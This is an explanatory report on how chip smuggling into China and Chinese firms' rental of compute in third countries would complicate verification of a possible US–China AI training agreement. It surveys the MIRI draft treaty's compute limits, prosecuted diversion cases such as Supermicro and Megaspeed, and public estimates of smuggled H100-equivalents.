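# Chip smuggling and third-country cloud computing as gaps in US–China AI verification

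## What would a US–China agreement check, and why does compute abroad matter?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI development. If they made one, each would want evidence that the other was not secretly training forbidden models, and much of that evidence would have to come from the computer chips used to train them. Some of those chips would be hard to inspect. Smugglers have brought restricted American chips into China, where the owners have strong reasons not to disclose them. Other chips are in data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, under governments that may never sign such an agreement, and Chinese companies rent them remotely.

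### Chips, compute and the size of a training run

To train a large AI model, a developer runs a program that makes predictions from a large amount of data, measures how wrong they were, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error, and repeats the process. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor that does enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. The American company Nvidia makes two well-known examples, the H100 and the newer B200. "Compute" means the capacity that such chips supply and, loosely, the chips themselves.

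The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Size is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them would mean little. The usual solution is to convert every stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of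 the numbers it handles. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, and a chip with twice that score counts as two H100-equivalents, whoever made it. The paper lists the CloudMatrix 384, from the Chinese company Huawei, among the systems large enough to need monitoring.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their paper contains a full draft treaty, which makes it a convenient example of what inspectors might have to check.

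Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead only after the developer's government had reported it, with its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both countries had approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The cap for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The parameters of many strong models are already public, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop people from greatly improving them.

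These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. The ban would therefore stop many developers from training at a scale they have already reached. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that need further study, and they deliberately guessed low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

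To support the rule about training, a rule about chips would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists can afford. Chips in different places count as "together" if fast links join them or if they work on the same job. According to the draft, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24.

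Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do than count chips, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and afterwards the model already exists. Code and data are hard to monitor because anyone can copy them in minutes and carry them out on a drive. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical, specialised and expensive. Frontier development takes thousands of them, and Taiwan manufactures most of the world's supply, so inspectors tracking new chips would have few factories to watch.

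Compute is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes a less accurate one over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same assurance. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would have no hardware to count when checking that restriction, so they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

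Hidden chips also matter more when the compute limit is lower. If a ban began at 10^26 FLOP, an evader would need a hundred times as many chips to break it as to break MIRI's limit in the same time, and a few undeclared racks would not be a concern. Smuggled and rented chips are therefore a problem partly because limits like MIRI's are strict, and a looser agreement could tolerate more of both.

### Honest sites and incomplete lists

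One of a verifier's two jobs is to check that parties follow the rules at the sites they have declared. A declaration is a party's formal list of what the agreement covers. Each party to the MIRI draft would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and to hand over a register with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the coalition's technical body certified their destruction. Inspectors at the sites would try to establish what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or only running an existing one. This is a hard engineering problem, and today's chips have few built-in features to help with it, but the inspectors would at least have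 physical access to the machines.

The other job is to check that the declaration is complete. Inspectors could visit every declared data hall, find nothing wrong, and still miss a training run in a building that nobody declared. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the 97 production facilities that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the more than 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. Those figures are good evidence that states will accept inspection of what they declare, but much weaker evidence that anyone would find what a state left out.

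Scher and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that the problem won't fade by itself as new, carefully tracked chips outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. A hidden cluster remains just as powerful when the monitored stock grows.

Neither government would trust the other's voluntary list of chips, because each would assume the other was holding some back. Technical safeguards inside the chips would not solve this problem, because an owner whose chips nobody can locate may decline to install the necessary update. Under the draft, the search for chips would combine intelligence, supply-chain records, power data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

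Smuggled chips make a declaration incomplete because they are hidden. China's duties under an agreement would cover a cluster of smuggled chips on Chinese territory, but the seller's records name a different buyer or country, the owner keeps the machines out of sight, and the Chinese government may not have a full list itself. If an American inspector later learns of a cluster missing from the Chinese register, the inspector cannot easily tell whether Beijing cheated or a company deceived both governments.

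Chips rented abroad are easier to find than smuggled chips, but harder to bring under an agreement. Satellites can photograph a large data centre in Malaysia, and its owner may well advertise it. However, the draft makes each party responsible for the clusters within its own jurisdiction, so declaring that data centre would fall to Malaysia. If Malaysia has not joined, no one would declare it, and inspectors could know the address but have no right to enter. They also could not learn much about the customers from outside, since one building can serve many tenants and a tenant can be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

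Under the draft, each party also promises not to permit training above the limits by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A lawyer could read those words as covering a Beijing company wherever its rented chips are. On that reading the training run would be a violation, but inspectors still could not enter the site. A Chinese negotiator would likewise want to know what happens in the data centres that American cloud companies run in many countries. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by both powers to draw in nearly every other state, which would bring most host countries under the rules. A treaty between the two governments alone would not bind those countries.

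### Denying chips and showing compliance

Governments already try to track AI chips, but they do so to enforce export controls, by which one state denies goods to another. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and decides which chips need a licence. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China did not consent to these controls and gains nothing by helping to enforce them. Verification requires each state to consent to checks by the other, which it does because it wants the other to believe that it complies.

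Export controls and verification agreements also succeed under different conditions. An export control works if the chips never reach China. Under an agreement like MIRI's, China could own a very large number of H100-equivalents and still comply fully, as long as it kept them at declared sites and didn't use them for forbidden training. Even a smuggled chip would not be a problem for the verifier once it was registered.

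Smuggled chips would be difficult to get onto the register, because an owner who declares one admits to having it, and the serial number could lead American investigators back to the seller. Export controls therefore give owners a reason to hide chips even if they have no plan to break a treaty. An agreement that ignored this would probably begin with a false declaration, and avoiding one might require some form of amnesty. A control that covers only shipments to China also misses companies that rent chips abroad, because they never take delivery of the chips.

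Under the MIRI draft, members would verify one another, while export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would apply mainly to countries that did not join.

### Where the talks stand

The two governments are far from negotiating any of this. Their present talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but the US at first issued no parallel statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this mismatch as significant. Pressure for something more technical came from the industry. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

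President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September led to statements on AI from both governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, unrelated to the narrower meaning in the MIRI draft. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the same two items but used the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word. They commit the two countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026)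 points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

Within days, the two governments were taking rather different positions. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a remark Stan also reported. Trump went further on 29 September, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). By 2 October he had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*,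 2026).

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is more definite than an exchange of views, but counting chips would not test it, because it concerns how armed forces make decisions rather than what anyone trains. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work in practice. None of the AI commitments that the two governments have announced since September provides for verification or sets a limit on training that an inspector could check.

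Scholars have gone further than officials. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how broad goals for AI governance could become concrete claims that another country can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

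## How have restricted chips been smuggled into China?

Most of the smuggling that prosecutors have described began as an ordinary sale. Someone bought servers from an American manufacturer and falsely named a company in Southeast Asia as the user. In the largest cases, the smugglers moved whole servers, which are rack-mounted computers that often hold eight AI chips each.

Much of the record consists of allegations that no court has tested. Defendants have pleaded guilty in two of the cases below, Supermicro and Hao Global. The most publicized case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, is still under criminal investigation.

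### The route of a smuggled server

Nvidia designs its chips, but companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build them into servers. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so it often does not deal directly with the final user. The server maker knows its customer mainly from a purchase order and a statement naming the end user, the company that will run the machines. In the cases that prosecutors have described most fully, this statement was the main falsehood. Naming a false end user mattered because a seller needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to China but generally not to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS extended the licence requirement to those three countries in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

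The company named on the order is a front, or pass-through. It takes delivery, so the maker's shipping records are accurate up to that point. Customs officers in the third country then see an import or transit declaration, and the servers may cross several borders. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), described servers that companies under investigation had exported through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them on from Malaysia, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could not tell from Singaporean paperwork alone and had to ask other governments for records.

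A broker connects the front company to the customer in China and knows both parties, but nothing the broker knows has to appear in a government filing. On the last leg, smugglers may use shipping papers and boxes that hide the contents.

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Once smuggled servers are in the country, a seller can therefore issue a normal invoice for them. Bloomberg found such invoices in the records of China's State Taxation Administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. They list about 300 Supermicro and Dell servers, which the Chinese company Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. It is unclear where Sharetronic got the servers or which chips they held, but every chip they could have held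 was under US export controls at the time. These invoices suggest that the Chinese government could compile at least a partial list of smuggled servers from its tax records, if an agreement gave it a reason to.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert advanced American AI technology. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The main public account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, does not name the manufacturer. Supermicro identified itself when it said that it was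 not a defendant and had put Liaw and Chang on leave, as Converge Digest reported.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives at a Southeast Asian business, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. To get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly created false records naming Company-1 as the end user. The servers contained H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026), and nobody had a licence to send them to China.

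Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that people often misquote as the value smuggled. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, they also allege, without giving a dollar figure, that most of the servers went to China and that Company-1 could not have stored or used what it was buying.

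Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, about three months after that rush of shipments. Prosecutors say that the real servers were gone by then and that the defendants had arranged for thousands of non-working replicas to be placed where Company-1 claimed to keep its stock. According to TechStory, Chang is also accused of keeping auditors out of parts of the data centres and of trying to get a reviewer he considered favourable.

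Some of the same dummies were used again when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas in a rented warehouse, moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage. Its announcement did not explain whether the inspectors were deceived or how investigators first discovered the scheme. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so officials already had suspicions by then.

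Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026, summarising Reuters). His plea is the strongest evidence so far that the conspiracy existed, but it does not settle the dollar figures or prove anything against Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

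### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a cloud company that buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. It grew out of 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, and took its present name around March 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the story. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

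Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 chips. They may be in China, but some could have been in storage, in transit or lawfully resold when Nvidia took its inventory, and converting server counts into chip counts adds error. Epoch AI's model allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. In their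 November 2026 statement, the two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not allege a crime.

Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations by Megaspeed and several other companies. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed when BIS visited on 24 June. Singaporean police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport. By February 2026 they had concluded that they lacked the evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at the company. They issued a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

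Malaysia, where many of the chips were supposed to be, has also been slow to reach a public finding. Its police began investigating US allegations of diversion through the country in April 2025. In November 2026, the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)). The trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any of the chips it imported (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). The ministry also said it had never cleared either company (The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026)).

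Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When Bloomberg's story appeared in late 2025, the company said it followed all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to MEXC. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would count all its GPUs and check its compliance, and said it had cooperated with BIS inspections (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A full count would be useful because the dispute is about where the chips are. But Megaspeed chose the firm, and an outsider would need the serial numbers and site access to confirm the result.

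Eleven days later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List, so nobody may send them American-controlled goods without a licence, which BIS will presume against granting. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not state that diversion had taken place.

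### Singapore's 917 servers

The Singaporean investigation that began in February 2025 has led to charges against another group of companies, including the three that make up the Aperia Group. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the group's executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li Ming, the controller of a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, is accused of posing as an employee and telling Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others.

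In November 2026 police charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, with 41 offences. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The purchases ran from May 2024 to February 2025 (EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)). Police allege that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud and that Shi had reason to know it. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Five people and six companies now face charges, none of which has been proven.

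Even convictions would not settle the most important question, which is whether the servers reached China. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have charged the defendants with lying to suppliers and handling the proceeds. To win, they need to show that the Aperia companies were not the real end users, but they do not need to show where the servers ended up. The authorities have said only that the servers went to Malaysia and perhaps onward.

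### Smaller shipments

The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Most of the individual cases involve far less hardware than Supermicro's. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, intending to ship them through Thailand. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a separate alleged conspiracy by four US residents, including Hon Ning Ho of Tampa, to export Nvidia GPUs to China. Both cases had only reached the charging stage when the department announced them. The Hao Global case is better established because it led to a plea deal. Epoch AI attributes 1,776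 H100s to that case and notes that, according to the plea deal, they are believed to have reached China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and identified three pathways. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. In the second, restricted GPUs passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS used trade data to find 50 such shipments made between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The third pathway is opaque company ownership. Here, C4ADS examined Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners it says may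 have ties to China.

The 50 shipments were worth about $270,000 each, slightly less than one of Sharetronic's servers, and together they come to only about half of one percent of Company-1's purchases. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Its method tends to catch shipments whose customs forms name a restricted chip, and would mostly miss a scheme that used unmarked boxes and invented end users. Estimates of the total therefore have to allow for a lot of undetected smuggling.

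### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia previously argued in public that large-scale smuggling made little commercial sense. When Bloomberg reported Chinese plans for data centres with more than 100,000 restricted chips, the company replied that online enquiries for GPUs do not amount to a working data centre. It also said that it does not service or repair restricted chips and that building a data centre with smuggled hardware was inefficient and costly, as RCR Wireless reported in *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. These objections apply to carelessly assembled clusters, but a buyer with good engineers might manage without Nvidia's help.

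Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Southeast Asia. In late 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the company had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. However, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list about six months earlier, soon after investigators asked for its sales records. A seller can reasonably drop a customer that is under investigation without having found anything wrong, but the public statement alone gave the wrong impression of how Nvidia was treating Megaspeed.

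More recently, Nvidia has said that it complies with export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware that leaves its authorised channels, according to Patel. It cannot track a server that a front company resells in secret, but it did count the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, and that count is half of the evidence for the missing 50,000. EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) that Nvidia's customer screening came under renewed scrutiny in December 2026.

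### Which checks failed, and which worked?

Paper checks performed worst. An end-user statement depends on the honesty of the person who signs it, and in both the Supermicro and Aperia cases the signers were allegedly part of the fraud. Supermicro's compliance staff had an especially hard task because one of the men who allegedly arranged the false documents sat on the company's board. A verifier who accepted a declaration based on the owner's records could be deceived in the same way. Company registers can also mislead. According to Cheong, Huang left Megaspeed in November 2023, on the day two new directors were appointed, yet American and Singaporean officials both describe her as its chief executive in June 2025.

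Visits worked better only where the visitors could compare what they saw with something else. Supermicro's auditors and the Commerce Department's inspectors both checked Company-1's stock in person, but the alleged conspirators knew about the visits in time to prepare. Boxes, labels and serial-number stickers are easy to copy or move. The replica servers did not work, so an inspector could have exposed them by switching on a few at random. The stacks of boxed servers were also suspicious, since few companies spend billions of dollars on AI hardware and leave it in a warehouse.

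Inspectors sometimes visit for reasons other than detecting diversion. Epoch AI cites a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia. The inspectors wanted to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted and resold. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, they could question Huang but could not count servers in Malaysia.

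Comparing records from independent sources was more productive. Someone found the Megaspeed gap by comparing customs data from two countries with an inventory of the sites. Each number looked unremarkable alone, and Megaspeed would have had to falsify both consistently to hide the difference. The allegation that Company-1 had nowhere to put its purchases rests on a similar comparison between its orders and what its buildings could hold. Verifiers could routinely check orders against a buyer's floor space and electricity supply before a shipment leaves, instead of three months afterwards.

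People with inside knowledge have also helped expose smuggling. Singapore's investigation into the servers sent to Malaysia began with an anonymous tip, which the minister responsible said did not come from any government. Sun, who pleaded guilty, may provide more information if he testifies. Footage from the warehouse cameras was some of the most vivid evidence in the Supermicro case, but it isn't clear that it first exposed the scheme.

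Even the checks that worked were slow, partly because governments did not share information. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and Singapore since February 2025, but by Singapore's account its officials learned of the American interest only in June. When Singaporean police then sought information about Supermicro, the company cooperated only to a limited extent. The police have repeatedly asked US authorities for help since July 2025, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that they had received little. These delays occurred even though the two countries have friendly relations and were investigating some of the same trade. American and Chinese inspectors would have less reason to trust each other, so an agreement between their governments would need to specify in advance which sales, customs and site records each side must hand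 over, and how quickly.

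## How many chips were smuggled, and how much hidden compute would matter?

No government has published a count of the smuggled chips in China. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calculated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. However, a few dozen hidden chips would be enough to break a strict training limit within months, so the exact total hardly matters for an agreement with such a limit.

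### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI estimated both the number of chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and the number resold in China. The two should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain somewhere and be acquired by a buyer in China.

The researchers collected diversion cases in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts they knew had failed. Their list has twelve entries, ranging from six chips attributed to a college student to the servers in the Supermicro case. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is higher because many of the chips were B200s, each about as fast as 2.5 H100s.

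Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up nine-tenths of that total, and both figures are uncertain. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors put a dollar value on only some of the servers they say went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers did. Electricity figures lend some support to this assumption. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The company that reportedly received them is in Bangkok, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

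The Megaspeed figure is less certain. Epoch AI allowed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips went to China. Nvidia has since said that it visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Grunewald, who reports this, notes that Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the total across the listed cases falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

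The researchers then made two general corrections. Because some reports are false or exaggerated, they assumed that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%. Because other schemes have never become public, they divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has been publicly reported, using a middle value of about 25%.

Middle values show roughly how the calculation works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI did this more carefully with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range. Its diversion-side estimate had a median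 of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Counting the sellers in China

Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI drew on such reports to assume there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024. It assumed a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists were counting vendors.

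The model then multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, but the evidence on sales is thin. It assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a nearly sixtyfold range. For April to July 2025, the researchers raised the upper limit to 40,000 a year. The US had just restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during those months. A single seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled nearly $400 million of that.

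Some buyers arrange their own imports without a middleman. The researchers guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through middlemen and scaled up their total to include the rest. The resulting resale-based estimate had a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two sides by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on diversion, which rests on more cases with specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both sides have a small chance of a very high total and one very high result pulls up any average that includes it. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. They are probably not entirely independent, because both sides draw on some of the same brokers' deals.

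The report also states that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. This is slightly too strong, because the simulation gives a little more than a 5% chance of a lower figure.

### How independent are the estimates?

Two other public estimates are lower. The older one comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS's best guess for 2023 had been only hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023).

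Grunewald and Fist considered two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips and pass them to vendors in China. They multiplied 38 to 150 vendors by 17 to 1,000 chips a month each. In the other, between one and ten real cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending on 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route was operating at scale in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The later suspicions about Megaspeed fit the cloud route, which Grunewald and Fist had considered fairly unlikely.

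As a rough check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers mentioned implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because some listings may be fake and the largest deals would not appear on a public website.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, added the CNAS figure for 2024 to its own simulation for 2025, which had a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each of the 2024 chips as one H100, the total through 2025 was 452,000. The analyst learned of the Supermicro case while working on the estimate, and including that one case raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000. Another case of that size could shift any of these totals just as much.

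| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the gap between the last two estimates comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI counts 466,000 physical chips through 2025, about 23% more than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher. It assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the similar B300s, whereas ChinaTalk's total implies more H100s. For 2024, it assumes a smaller share of older, slower A100s than CNAS does.

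The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share sources, so their agreement confirms less than it appears to. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS total for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales range from the CNAS model. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The diversion count is the most independent evidence, but two disputed cases dominate it.

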